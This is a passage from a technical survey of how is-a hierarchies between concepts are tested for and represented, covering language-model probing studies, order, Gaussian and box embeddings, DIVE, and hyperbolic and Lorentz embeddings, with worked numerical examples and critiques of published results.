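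*Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs* (Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka, 2026) uses a harder test that replaces the words with their dictionary definitions. This makes the intended sense clear and prevents a model from relying on how often two words occur together. The model is given each pair of definitions in both orders and must classify the relation each time. If the relation is hypernymy in one order, it is hyponymy in the other, and the pair counts as correct only if both classifications are right.

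Of 17 models, including versions of Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and GPT-5.6, only eight did significantly better than random guessing. For hypernymy, the two answers were often inconsistent. The test was demanding, because the models had to answer with a single digit and without reasoning, and the definitions came in five languages. The overall score also gives equal weight to hypernymy, part-of relations and antonymy, although hypernymy accounts for 76% of the pairs. The result is weak evidence about what these models can work out when they can reason first. It is more relevant to activations, because it suggests that a model may not represent the relation between two concepts as soon as it reads their descriptions.

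### Property inheritance

A model's inferences can also reveal a hierarchy. If birds have some property, robins should have it too. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2025) tested whether language models make this inference. They used made-up properties so that the models could not rely on remembered facts. A typical question was "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?"

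Their 4,032 pairs covered 44 categories. Half paired a category with one of its members, and the rest paired it with a non-member that was sometimes very similar to the category and sometimes very different. They measured similarity with two sets of vectors, one fitted to people's choices of the odd one out among three objects and the other computed from text. They then compared the probabilities that four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters gave to "yes" and "no".

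The models gave the correct answer for 79% to 90% of pairs, but similarity also affected their answers. These are examples from Gemma 2 9B:

| If garden tools have the property, does this have it? | Member | Similarity to "garden tool" | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shovel | yes | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Hose | yes | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Spear | no | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Ham | no | 0.13 | 0.01 |

The probability of "yes" is higher for the hose than for the spear, although the hose is less similar to a garden tool, so membership has an effect beyond similarity. Across all pairs, this probability had a rank correlation of 0.59 to 0.68 with the similarity based on human choices. Some of this correlation is due to membership, because members are usually more similar to their category than non-members.

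Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the part of the activation that determines the answer. They used distributed alignment search, which learns a set of directions along which activation values can be copied from one prompt to another. If a prompt contains "birds" and "orchids", replacing that part of its activation with the corresponding part from a prompt containing "birds" and "robins" should change the answer from "no" to "yes".

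With a balanced mix of test pairs, the copied part had the expected effect 80% to 85% of the time. On a harder set of only dissimilar members and similar non-members, the rate fell to 63% to 67%. With similarity measured from text instead, the drop was much smaller, from 86–90% to 81–85%. The paper concludes that taxonomy and similarity are "fundamentally entangled" in the models. The degree of entanglement depends on the measure of similarity, and some of the drop may occur because the models' own answers are less reliable on the harder pairs. Still, even a direction that controls the model's answer may respond partly to similarity instead of membership.

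The models were also often insensitive to the direction of the relation. When Rodriguez and colleagues reversed the question and asked whether birds are daxable if robins are, the models switched from "yes" to "no" for only 24% to 49% of the true pairs. Answering "yes" both times may be reasonable, since other birds may well share a property of robins, but it means that success at inheritance does not prove that a model represents which term is broader.

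### Categories learned from text and applied to images

Xu and colleagues tested whether category knowledge learned from text alone carries over to pictures. They connected a language model to an image encoder trained without text, and trained only a small network, the projector, to translate between them. The training questions named specific objects, such as "Is there a koala in this image?" In the strictest version, the projector's training data never paired a picture with its correct broad category, such as "animal". The test then asked about these categories in new pictures.

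With Qwen3-8B as the language model, the system reached a macro F1 of 78.4, compared with 39.2 for always giving the more common answer. Smaller models also succeeded, but versions with random weights instead of weights learned from text stayed close to chance. The knowledge that koalas are animals must therefore have come from the language model.

One explanation is that the model applies a rule such as "if it is a crow, it is a bird". To test this, Xu and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training pictures:

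| Training labels | Macro F1 on categories missing from training |
|---|---|
| Correct | 78.4 |
| Shuffled within a category, such as "crow" for penguins | 79.8 |
| Shuffled across categories, such as "crow" for kayaks | 50.0 |

The score fell to about the level of random guessing when the pictures in a category no longer resembled each other. A rule would have worked equally well in all three cases, because a picture labelled "crow" would always count as a bird. In a smaller experiment, whole categories exchanged labels, so that bird names went with pictures of school supplies. The score was 51.5, not significantly different from the 57.5 for correct labels. The score seems to depend on the members of a category resembling each other, even if they are the wrong objects.

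This suggests that the projector places similar pictures close together, in a region that the language model already associates with the broad category. If so, the category would extend to inputs the model had never seen labelled with it, which would be encouraging for anyone looking for a general concept direction. This may work less well for a concept such as "deception", whose instances can look very different from each other.

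### Where the relation should appear

Most current language models process text from left to right. In "A sparrow is an animal", the activation for "sparrow" may already contain the information that sparrows are animals, but it cannot contain the result of comparing "sparrow" with "animal", because the model has not yet processed "animal". Information about the relation should therefore appear at the second term or later. If the prompt stops just before the category, as in "A sparrow is a kind of", this information should appear by the end of the prompt.

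The copying experiments by Rodriguez and colleagues fit this prediction. Copying had little effect at the first noun but worked well at the last token of the second noun and at the end of the prompt. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) provides indirect support. Training on images improved models' answers to text questions about categories without noticeably changing their knowledge of the categories. It did change how the models represented questions that contained two related terms.

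A probe on such activations can still score well without detecting the relation between the two words. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, trained linear probes on sentences such as "The word dog relates to animal", averaging the activations of all the tokens. With five possible labels, the probe at the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B recognised 75% of pairs whose second word was broader and 84% of pairs whose second word was narrower. Averaging removes the order of the tokens, so the probe could not have told these two cases apart if each activation had represented only its own word. But the activations might record only that a general word came second.

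A stricter test would use each word equally often in true and false pairs, such as the true pairs (sparrow, animal) and (banana, fruit) and the false pairs (sparrow, fruit) and (banana, animal). If the prediction is right, a probe for the relation should perform at chance on activations from the first term and succeed only from the second term onward.

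## Order, density and box embeddings

Cosine is symmetric, so it cannot express an is-a relation. Formulas such as WeedsPrec add a direction when they compare two finished vectors. Other researchers built the direction into training, so that the positions or shapes of the learned representations show which concept falls under which. Some trained on WordNet's links, and others used only text. Language models also learn from text, and their activations are not required to form a hierarchy, so the text-only results are the better guide to what activations might contain.

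### Order embeddings

Vendrov, Kiros and colleagues (2015), in *Order-Embeddings of Images and Language*, gave every concept a vector of non-negative numbers. They trained these order embeddings so that each number for a narrow concept is at least as large as the matching number for its broad concept. The most general concept lies at zero, and more specific ones lie farther out. If x is the narrow concept and y the broad one, the penalty for breaking the rule is

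E(x, y) = ‖max(0, y − x)‖²

To calculate the penalty, we subtract x from y, replace negative results with zero and add up the squares. Suppose "bird" is at (1, 2) and "sparrow" is at (2, 3). In the correct direction, x is "sparrow" and y is "bird", so y − x is (−1, −1) and the penalty is 0. If we swap them, y − x is (1, 1) and the penalty is 2.

Unlike a linear classifier's score, this penalty is not a sum of separate terms for each word, so it can reject mismatched pairs. In a different layout, "animal" is at (1, 0), "fruit" at (0, 1), "sparrow" at (2, 0) and "banana" at (0, 2). The pairs (sparrow, animal) and (banana, fruit) then have a penalty of 0, while (sparrow, fruit) and (banana, animal) have a penalty of 1.

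The rule is transitive. If every number for "sparrow" is at least as large as the one for "bird", and every number for "bird" is at least as large as the one for "animal", then the same is true of "sparrow" and "animal". But this is guaranteed only when the penalties are exactly zero, and Vendrov and colleagues accepted any pair with a penalty below a cut-off. Suppose "animal", "bird" and "sparrow" had the values 2, 1.5 and 1 in one position. The pairs (sparrow, bird) and (bird, animal) would each have a penalty of 0.25, but (sparrow, animal) would have a penalty of 1, so a cut-off of 0.5 would include the first two pairs and exclude the third.

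### Gaussian embeddings

Vilnis and McCallum (2014), in *Word Representations via Gaussian Embedding*, represented each word by a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions. Its mean gives the word's position and its variance gives its width. A broad term should have a wide distribution that covers the narrower ones of its hyponyms. Vilnis and McCallum measured this with the KL divergence, which is low when y gives high probability to the places where x is concentrated. In one dimension, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is

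KL(x → y) = ln[σ(y)/σ(x)] + [σ(x)² + (μ(x) − μ(y))²] / [2σ(y)²] − 1/2

If "sparrow" has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and "bird" has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the divergence is 0.44 from "sparrow" to "bird" and 1.31 from "bird" to "sparrow".

However, width can have more than one cause. Vilnis and McCallum found that "coldness" had a large variance for such an uncommon word, which they attributed to its several senses.

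### Box embeddings

In an order embedding, each concept is a point, and all the points at or beyond it form a cone. The cone of "sparrow" lies inside the cone of "bird". Any two of these cones overlap because they extend to infinity, so order embeddings cannot represent the fact that nothing is both a sparrow and a banana.

The problem becomes clearer in a later version by Lai and Hockenmaier, which gives each cone a probability of e⁻ˢ, where s is the sum of the concept's numbers. With "sparrow" at (2, 3) and "banana" at (4, 1), each has a probability of e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. Their cones overlap from (4, 3) outwards, and this overlap has a probability of e⁻⁷. The probability that a banana is a sparrow is therefore e⁻⁷/e⁻⁵, or 14%, which is 20 times the 0.7% probability that anything is a sparrow. *Probabilistic Embedding of Knowledge Graphs with Box Lattice Measures* (Vilnis, Li and colleagues, 2018)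 proved that in this version, learning that one concept applies can never make another less likely.

They solved this by giving the regions an upper limit as well as a lower one in every dimension, which turns the cones into boxes. The volume of a box is the concept's probability, and

P(bird | sparrow) = volume of the overlap / volume of the sparrow box

Here is an example in two dimensions:

| Concept | Horizontal range | Vertical range | Area |
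|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 0.1–0.6 | 0.2–0.8 | 0.30 |
| sparrow | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.9 | 0.10 |
| fish | 0.7–0.9 | 0.2–0.7 | 0.10 |

The sparrow box sticks out of the top of the bird box, and their overlap has an area of 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The probability of "bird" given "sparrow" is therefore 0.08/0.10 = 80%, while the probability of "sparrow" given "bird" is 0.08/0.30 = 27%. The bird and fish boxes do not touch, so nothing can be both a bird and a fish.

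In an artificial example with 19 concepts, the boxes also produced sensible probabilities for combinations of concepts, although Vilnis, Li and colleagues had trained them only on single concepts and pairs. The probability of "grizzly bear" was 12%, but it rose to 38% given "omnivore" and "brown" and fell to zero given "white".

If two boxes overlap, P(y | x) is higher than P(x | y) exactly when y has the larger box. Comparing the two probabilities therefore never produces a cycle in which each concept is broader than the next. KL divergence can produce one, as Vilnis, Li and colleagues showed with five Gaussians. But the comparison only shows which concept is more general. Concluding that a sparrow is a bird also requires P(bird | sparrow) to be close to 1.

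### Results from a known hierarchy

Vendrov and colleagues tested order embeddings on WordNet. They listed every pair of a concept and something above it at any distance, which gave 838,073 pairs of 82,192 concepts. They set aside 4,000 pairs for testing and another 4,000 for choosing settings such as the cut-off, and trained on the rest. To make false pairs, they replaced one concept in a true pair with a random one. Vilnis, Li and colleagues later used the same split:

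| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained vectors compared by cosine | 84.2% |
| Gaussian embeddings | 86.6% |
| Transitive closure, without learning | 88.2% |
| Order embeddings | 90.6% |
| Order embeddings with probabilities | 91.6% |
| Box embeddings | 92.2% |

The transitive closure accepts a pair only if it follows from known links. For example, if the training data contain (sparrow, bird) and (bird, animal), it accepts (sparrow, animal). This rule alone is 88.2% accurate. Order embeddings make only about a fifth fewer errors, and box embeddings make about a third fewer.

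The test also barely measures whether a model gets the direction right. Random replacement seldom produces a reversed pair such as (bird, sparrow), so a symmetric measure can reach 84.2%. Most concepts in the new test pairs also appear in training pairs, from which the model learns a vector for each concept. The experiment shows that these geometries can store a hierarchy and fill in some missing links, but not that anything similar develops without WordNet. Vilnis, Li and colleagues even trained each box's volume to match the share of WordNet concepts below its concept.

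### Results from text alone

Vilnis and McCallum also learned Gaussian embeddings from about three billion tokens of text, without any is-a labels. On LEDS, KL divergence had an average precision of 0.80, compared with 0.73 for the cosine between the means. This advantage depended on learning the Gaussians' widths during training. When they instead calculated the widths from how scattered a word's contexts were around its existing vector, KL divergence scored 0.68 and cosine 0.71.

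Giving a word several Gaussians, one for each sense, might correct the widths of ambiguous words. *Multimodal Word Distributions* (2017) tested this on LEDS, where it improved the results with KL divergence by only about two percentage points.

In *Word2Box*, Dasgupta, Boratko and colleagues (2021) learned a box for each word from text. The boxes matched human similarity ratings better than word2vec did on 11 of 13 datasets, and removing from the box for "bank" the part it shares with the box for "river" left words such as "barclays" and "hsbc". However, these boxes overlap when words fit into similar passages, and Dasgupta and colleagues did not test whether the box for "bird" contains the one for "sparrow".

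Distributional inclusion vector embedding (DIVE) has the most thorough hypernymy tests of these methods. Chang, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Inclusion Vector Embedding for Unsupervised Hypernymy Detection*, wanted vectors of about 100 numbers that preserve the inclusion of contexts. They learned non-negative vectors for words and contexts, so that the inner product of w and c approximates

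log[count(w, c) × V / (count(c) × k)]

where V is the size of the vocabulary and k is a constant. This is PMI with the word's own frequency multiplied back in. If every number for "bird" is at least as large as the one for "sparrow", its inner product with every context is at least as large too, because no context has negative numbers. "Bird" should then occur at least as often as "sparrow" in each context. The order is the reverse of an order embedding, where the broad concept has the smaller numbers.

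Chang and colleagues scored each pair by multiplying the cosine of the two vectors by the difference between the sums of their entries. The table compares this score with two alternatives trained on the same text. The values are AP, except for HyperLex, where they are rank correlations with human ratings.

| Dataset | Chance | Word2vec, cosine | Gaussian, KL | DIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLESS | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
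| EVALution | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Lenci and Benotto | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Weeds and colleagues | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Medical nouns | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| LEDS | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Pairs from 79 relations | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Nouns with similar contexts | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| HypeNet | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| WordNet test pairs | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
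| Average of these ten | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| HyperLex | 0 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

DIVE did best on nine of the 11 datasets. Cosine did best on the WordNet pairs, where the false pairs are random. Gaussian embeddings were barely better than cosine on average, and they scored 0.65 on LEDS, well below the 0.80 that Vilnis and McCallum reported. Chang and colleagues suggest that differences in text and settings may explain the gap. They used only 51.2 million tokens of Wikipedia, which they chose because the inclusion hypothesis held more often there than in Wikipedia as a whole.

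Frequency probably explains much of DIVE's success. Using only the difference between the sums, without the cosine, DIVE had an average AP of 0.321, compared with 0.327 for the full score. The same difference calculated from raw context counts, which amounts to comparing word frequencies, had 0.315. A score that first removes the overall size of the vectors, and so tests whether one word's mix of contexts includes the other's, reached only 0.253, just above chance at 0.232. DIVE compresses the information well, with about 20 numbers above zero per word against 3,808 for PPMI vectors, but it seems to preserve mainly generality and similarity.

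### Looking for these shapes in language models

If activations resemble order embeddings, the activation for "sparrow" should have all the properties of "bird" at least as strongly, plus some of its own. If they resemble DIVE embeddings, "bird" should have the larger values. The first seems more plausible, because DIVE's dimensions represent the topics in which a word occurs, while an activation describes a single occurrence. If activations resemble Gaussian embeddings, those for "bird", collected from many sentences, should be more spread out than those for "sparrow".

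*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) comes closest to a search for cones. Xiong represented attributes such as "can fly" and "has feathers" as directions in language model embeddings, and a concept as the region where all its attributes exceed their thresholds. These regions are cones, and adding an attribute makes them narrower. To test whether one concept falls under another, Xiong measured how strongly the narrow concept shows the attributes that matter most for the broad one.

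Xiong concludes from experiments on WordNet animals, plants, foods, events and kinds of cognition that the embeddings encode a lattice, a hierarchy in which any two concepts have a closest common broader concept and a closest common narrower one. Any table of objects and yes-or-no attributes produces a lattice, so the evidence has to come from how well this one matches WordNet. Xiong also had GPT-4o choose the attributes and label the objects, so the experiments test whether the embeddings contain a hierarchy that another model helped to define. An earlier paper, *From Tokens to Lattices* (Xiong and Staab, 2025), built such lattices from the probabilities that models like BERT assign to words in a prompt, not from activations.

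Tests for cones also need unrelated pairs for comparison. *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* (2026) examined image-text models trained with hyperbolic entailment cones, a related design in curved space. It found that some cones were so wide that they contained the correct items almost automatically.

Researchers have measured widths too, but not as a test of hypernymy. In *Accurate and Efficient Statistical Testing for Word Semantic Breadth*, Ehara (2026) measured how far a word's activations in BERT-type models spread around their average direction. Ehara checked the results against the number of senses in WordNet and notes that this kind of breadth is not equivalent to lexical entailment. "Mark", with 30 senses, had about seven times the spread of "colitis", which has one. Frequency is another likely confound. *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024) reports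 a variance in BERT of 254 for "once" and 81 for the rarer "winked", although "once" is not a broad category. A fair test would compare hypernyms and hyponyms with similar frequencies and numbers of senses.

*Beyond Single Concept Vector* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) represents a concept in Llama 2 or Gemma as a Gaussian fitted to the directions of 1,000 linear probes, each trained on a different sample of the same examples. A wide Gaussian shows that the direction depends heavily on the sample, not that the concept is broad.

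Nobody seems to have looked for boxes in activations. *PROMPT2BOX* (2026) comes close, but it trains new boxes to represent prompts instead of testing whether a model's own activations have that shape. A linear probe could not find a box, because it has only one boundary and accepts everything beyond it. Steering could test for one. If "bird" occupies a box, moving an activation along the "bird" direction should at first make the model treat the input as a bird, but moving it too far should take it out of the category. Very large steps can disrupt a model whatever their direction, so a researcher would need to compare the effect with that of equally large steps in random directions.

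## Hyperbolic embeddings

Order embeddings and boxes represent a hierarchy with shapes in flat space, while hyperbolic embeddings place concepts as points in a curved space that has far more room away from its centre. Since 2017, researchers have trained hyperbolic embeddings on WordNet and on text patterns, and have achieved high scores with very few dimensions. There is little evidence that language models arrange concepts this way without special training.

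### Why trees fit hyperbolic space

In a tree where every node has three children, each level has three times as many nodes as the one above. Suppose someone draws this tree with the root at the centre and each level on a circle one unit farther out. On flat paper, a circle of radius r has a circumference of 2πr, which grows much more slowly than the number of nodes. In the hyperbolic plane the circumference is 2π sinh r, which is close to πeʳ for large r, so it grows exponentially too:

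| Level | Nodes | Flat circumference | Hyperbolic circumference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 243 | 31 | 466 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 63 | 69,198 |

At level 10, each node has about 0.001 units of length on the flat circle but more than one unit on the hyperbolic circle. A tree with more children per node also fits in hyperbolic space if the gaps between its levels are wider.

The Poincaré ball is a way of drawing all of hyperbolic space inside a ball of radius 1. The distance between two points u and v is

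d(u, v) = arcosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / [(1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)])

where ‖u‖ is the ordinary length of u. Near the edge of the ball, 1 − ‖u‖² approaches zero, so distances grow without limit. A point at radius 0.99 is 5.29 from the centre. If a second point has the same radius but lies at a right angle to the first, ‖u − v‖² is 1.96, each bracket is 0.0199, and the distance is 9.89. The path through the centre is 10.59 long, so the direct route is only 7% shorter. In flat space it would be 29% shorter. In a tree there is no shortcut at all, because the only path from "sparrow" to "trout" runs through a common ancestor such as "animal".

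### Embedding WordNet

Nickel and Kiela (2017), in *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations*, represented 82,115 WordNet nouns as points in the Poincaré ball. The training data linked each noun to all its direct and indirect hypernyms, giving 743,241 pairs. Training moved linked nouns closer together than unlinked nouns.

Because the distance is symmetric, the training data gave no information about which noun in a pair was broader, but the broader nouns still tended to end up near the centre. "Animal" is linked to thousands of nouns and has to be close to all of them, which is possible only near the centre. A noun's distance from the centre therefore indicates how specific it is. This signal comes from the number of links a noun has in the training data, much as distributional measures of generality often rely on word frequency.

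To test reconstruction, Nickel and Kiela trained on all pairs and checked whether each noun was closer to its linked nouns than to the others. They scored the rankings by mean average precision (MAP), the average of the AP scores. With five dimensions, Poincaré embeddings had a MAP of 0.823 and flat (Euclidean) embeddings 0.024. To test link prediction, they held out some pairs during training, and Poincaré embeddings scored 0.825 and flat embeddings 0.024. Even with 200 dimensions, flat embeddings reached only 0.168 on reconstruction and 0.490 on link prediction.

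The five-dimensional embeddings also had a rank correlation of 0.512 with human ratings of the nouns in HyperLex, compared with 0.389 for flat ones. For this test, Nickel and Kiela had to add a penalty for pairs whose supposed hypernym was farther from the centre than the other word, because the distance between two words doesn't show which is the hypernym.

The Poincaré ball causes numerical problems near its edge. A point 20 units from the centre has a radius of 0.999999996, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to 1. *Understanding in Artificial Intelligence* gives an extreme case in its 2021 review: one method that constructs an embedding of WordNet directly needs about 500 bits per number. Nickel and Kiela (2018), in *Learning Continuous Hierarchies in the Lorentz Model of Hyperbolic Geometry*, avoided the unstable fraction by using different coordinates for the same space. The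 Lorentz model places points on a bowl-shaped surface with one extra coordinate, x₀, and calculates distance as

d(x, y) = arcosh(x₀y₀ − x₁y₁ − … − xₙyₙ)

Mean average precision on WordNet nouns rose from 0.118 to 0.305 with two dimensions and from 0.828 to 0.923 with five. However, with five dimensions, the rank correlation between a noun's radius and its relative depth in WordNet was only about 0.59, so radius is a rough guide to generality.

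### Entailment cones

To build the direction of the relation into the geometry, Ganea, Bécigneul and Hofmann (2018), in *Hyperbolic Entailment Cones for Learning Hierarchical Embeddings*, gave each concept a cone that opens away from the centre. Every point inside the cone of "bird" counts as a kind of bird. The angle between the cone's axis and its side is

ψ(x) = arcsin[K(1 − ‖x‖²) / ‖x‖]

With K = 0.1, this angle is 29° at radius 0.2, 9° at radius 0.5 and 1° at radius 0.9, so broad concepts near the centre have wide cones. Ganea and colleagues proved that if "sparrow" lies in the cone of "bird", the whole cone of "sparrow" does too, which makes the relation transitive. Two cones that point in different directions need not overlap, so, unlike order embeddings, cones can represent mutually exclusive categories.

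They trained the cones on WordNet's direct links plus a varying share of the pairs that follow from them, such as (sparrow, animal). The test pairs were other implied pairs, each with ten random false ones. These are the F1 scores with ten dimensions:

| Method | No implied pairs in training | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat embeddings | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Poincaré embeddings | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
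| Order embeddings | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Flat cones | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Hyperbolic cones | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

Every true test pair follows from direct links in the training data, so the transitive closure of those links would score 1, but the hyperbolic cones scored 0.32 in the first column. The fit was evidently inexact, and the cones, like order embeddings, are transitive only when the fit is exact.

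The advantage in the other columns may not come from curvature either. Ganea and colleagues initialized the hyperbolic cones with trained Poincaré embeddings and the flat cones with trained flat embeddings. When they initialized the flat cones with the Poincaré embeddings instead, the flat cones did as well as the hyperbolic ones. They note that this initialization has no mathematical justification, but the result suggests that a good starting arrangement mattered more than the space in which training continued.

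### Cones learned from text patterns

The embeddings described so far were learned from WordNet rather than from text. *Inferring Concept Hierarchies from Text Corpora via Hyperbolic Embeddings* (Le, Roller and colleagues, 2019) trains hyperbolic cones on the 431,000 pairs that Roller and colleagues had extracted with Hearst patterns. These pairs are noisy and even contain a cycle in which an area is a spot, a spot is a commercial, a commercial is a promotion and a promotion is an area, because "spot" and "area" each have several senses. Properly nested cones cannot form a cycle, so they cannot represent all four of these links.

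The cones, with 20 dimensions, did slightly better on most benchmarks than the smoothed PPMI scores, which used 300. AP rose from 0.76 to 0.81 on BLESS and from 0.84 to 0.89 on LEDS, while accuracy at predicting direction on BLESS fell from 0.96 to 0.94. The gain was larger when Le and colleagues reconstructed the animal branch of WordNet. True pairs ranked 25th on average among the false alternatives, compared with 57th for the best smoothed scores. For pairs that were not extracted but followed from two that were, such as (male horse, equine) from (male horse, horse) and (horse, equine), the average rank improved from 11 to 4.

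This comparison changes both the space and the training method, and Le and colleagues did not train flat cones on the same pairs. The choice of data clearly mattered, because an earlier hyperbolic model they cite, Poincaré GloVe, learned from ordinary word co-occurrence and had a rank correlation of 0.34 with HyperLex, compared with 0.59 for the cones trained on patterns.

### Flat space with enough dimensions

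Bansal and Benton (2021), in *Comparing Euclidean and Hyperbolic Embeddings on the WordNet Nouns Hypernymy Graph*, repeated the 2017 reconstruction test with Nickel and Kiela's own code. The first row below gives the published MAP, and the others come from the repetition:

| Embedding | 5 dimensions | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, as published | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
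| Flat, length at most 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Flat, any length | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Poincaré | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Flat embeddings match hyperbolic ones with 50 dimensions and do slightly better with 100. The published scores for flat embeddings were probably low because the length of the vectors was limited. Poincaré embeddings have to stay inside a ball of radius 1, but the distances between them can still grow without limit. Flat embeddings don't need this boundary, and it leaves them very little room. With 100 dimensions, raising the maximum length from 1 to 5 was enough to restore the full score. Nickel and Kiela confirmed that a restriction on the flat vectors had hurt the original results, but they did not confirm that it was this one.

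Extra dimensions help because volume in flat space grows as the radius raised to the number of dimensions. Doubling the radius multiplies the volume by four in two dimensions and by about a quadrillion in 50. Hyperbolic embeddings do have an advantage at 20 dimensions or fewer, and later work supports this. In *Hierarchical Retrieval* (2025), hyperbolic embeddings with 16 dimensions found more of the correct WordNet entries than flat ones, which found 43%, but they had trouble with close and distant hypernyms at the same time.

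Bansal and Benton did not repeat the link prediction test, so flat embeddings might still be worse at predicting missing links. But the argument that hyperbolic space saves dimensions hardly applies to language models, since even the smaller version of BERT has 768 dimensions per activation.

### Hierarchies in spacetime

The Lorentz model's formula also appears in the theory of relativity, and Anabalón, Garcés and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Meaning*, use relativity more directly. They represent each noun as an event with two space coordinates and a time. In relativity, one event can affect another only if light has time to travel between them. Anabalón and colleagues require every hypernym to be able to affect its hyponyms in this sense:

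time of hyponym − time of hypernym ≥ distance between them in space

Training starts with random positions and sets all times to zero. If "sparrow" is 0.5 units from "bird", the algorithm moves "sparrow" to just after time 0.5. To find a noun's parent, it picks the event with the smallest value of (time difference)² − (distance)² among those that could affect the noun. In batches of 10,000 nouns, this recovered the full chain of hypernyms for about 90% of the nouns. The algorithm then compares the remaining chains with WordNet and moves nouns until every chain is correct.

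Anabalón and colleagues embedded 82,115 nouns perfectly in three dimensions, but only after keeping a single chain of hypernyms for each noun. The paper compares this with Nickel and Kiela's hyperbolic embedding, which had a MAP of 92.8%. It misreports that MAP as 6.8, which is the percentage improvement in Nickel and Kiela's table. More importantly, the algorithm corrects its errors using the answers, and no links were held out for testing. A list of each noun's parent would also score perfectly. The experiment shows that three numbers per noun can store a tree, but it doesn't show that this geometry helps to discover one.

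The embedding also cannot represent mutually exclusive categories, because the regions that two events can affect always overlap eventually, as the cones of order embeddings do.

### Mapping activations into hyperbolic space

A learned map from activations to hyperbolic space can reveal a tree even if the activations have no hyperbolic shape. In *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained such a map, or probe, to recover a sentence's grammatical tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. The probe reduces each activation to 64 numbers and places the result in a Poincaré ball. Training pushes the squared distance between two words toward the number of links between them. On the seventh layer of BERT-base, the probe recovered 83.7% of links, versus 79.8% for a Euclidean probe.

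To check whether the hyperbolic probe was simply more flexible, Chen and colleagues also tested both probes on vectors without grammatical information from context. The hyperbolic probe scored slightly lower than the flat one on these vectors (25.8% versus 26.8%), which suggests that its advantage on BERT comes from the activations.

This result does not show that BERT's grammar needs curved space. Squared distances in flat space can match the distances in any tree exactly if each link has its own perpendicular direction, because the squared lengths of the links along a path then add up, by Pythagoras's theorem. A 20-word sentence has 19 links, and the probe has 64 dimensions. The hyperbolic map may just be easier to learn. The experiment also concerns the grammar of single sentences, not hypernymy.

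### Retraining a model with hyperbolic distances

Improving a model with hyperbolic training shows even less about its original activations, because the training can create the structure. He, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models as Hierarchy Encoders*, retrained models of the same type as BERT on is-a pairs from WordNet. The model reads the name of a concept and averages its token vectors into one. Each number in this vector lies between −1 and 1, so the whole vector fits in a ball whose radius is the square root of the number of dimensions. He and colleagues treated this as a Poincaré ball and trained the model on two goals:

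- A concept should be closer to its hypernym than to a concept that is not its hypernym.
- The hypernym should be closer to the centre than the hyponym.

Unlike the training for Nickel and Kiela's embeddings, this model's training therefore specifies which concept is broader. The model computes each vector from text, so it can also embed names that were not in the training data.

The retrained models beat the original models, conventionally fine-tuned ones and earlier hyperbolic embeddings. They did so on links implied by the training data, on unseen links and on other hierarchies, such as one of foods. Some of the false pairs in these tests were co-hyponyms rather than random concepts. This is good evidence that a language model can learn to encode a hierarchy this way, but these comparisons cannot separate the effect of curved space from that of the two training goals.

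A network that uses hyperbolic formulas does not necessarily have the benefits of hyperbolic space. *Fast and Geometrically Grounded Lorentz Neural Networks* (2026) found that layers built the usual way in the Lorentz model lose the ability to embed hierarchies efficiently, and proposed a different layer.

### Looking for trees in unmodified activations

In *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for tree-like distances in ten open models without retraining them or fitting a map. They measured Gromov hyperbolicity, which is calculated from sets of four points. Four points can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a sum of the distances within the two pairs. In a tree, the two largest sums are always equal, so half the difference between them shows how far the points depart from a tree. Yang and colleagues divided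 this value by the largest distance between any two points.

The sums for the corners of a square with sides of length 1 are 2, 2 and 2.83. Half the difference between the two largest is 0.41, and dividing that by the diagonal, 1.41, gives a score of 0.29, compared with 0 for a perfect tree.

Yang and colleagues report lower scores in the final layer than in the middle layers for every model and dataset, and conclude that activations become more tree-like towards the output. However, the triangle inequality limits this measure to at most 0.5, while the reported medians for one model's middle layers are about 0.995. The published numbers therefore cannot come from the published formula, and the trend is hard to trust until someone recalculates the scores.

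Even a correct low score would be weak evidence of an is-a hierarchy. The points are the tokens of a single prompt, such as a maths problem, and any tree among them might reflect grammar or the layout of the text. Points that are all equally far apart also score 0, because their distances match a tree in which every point connects directly to one central node, with no levels of categories.

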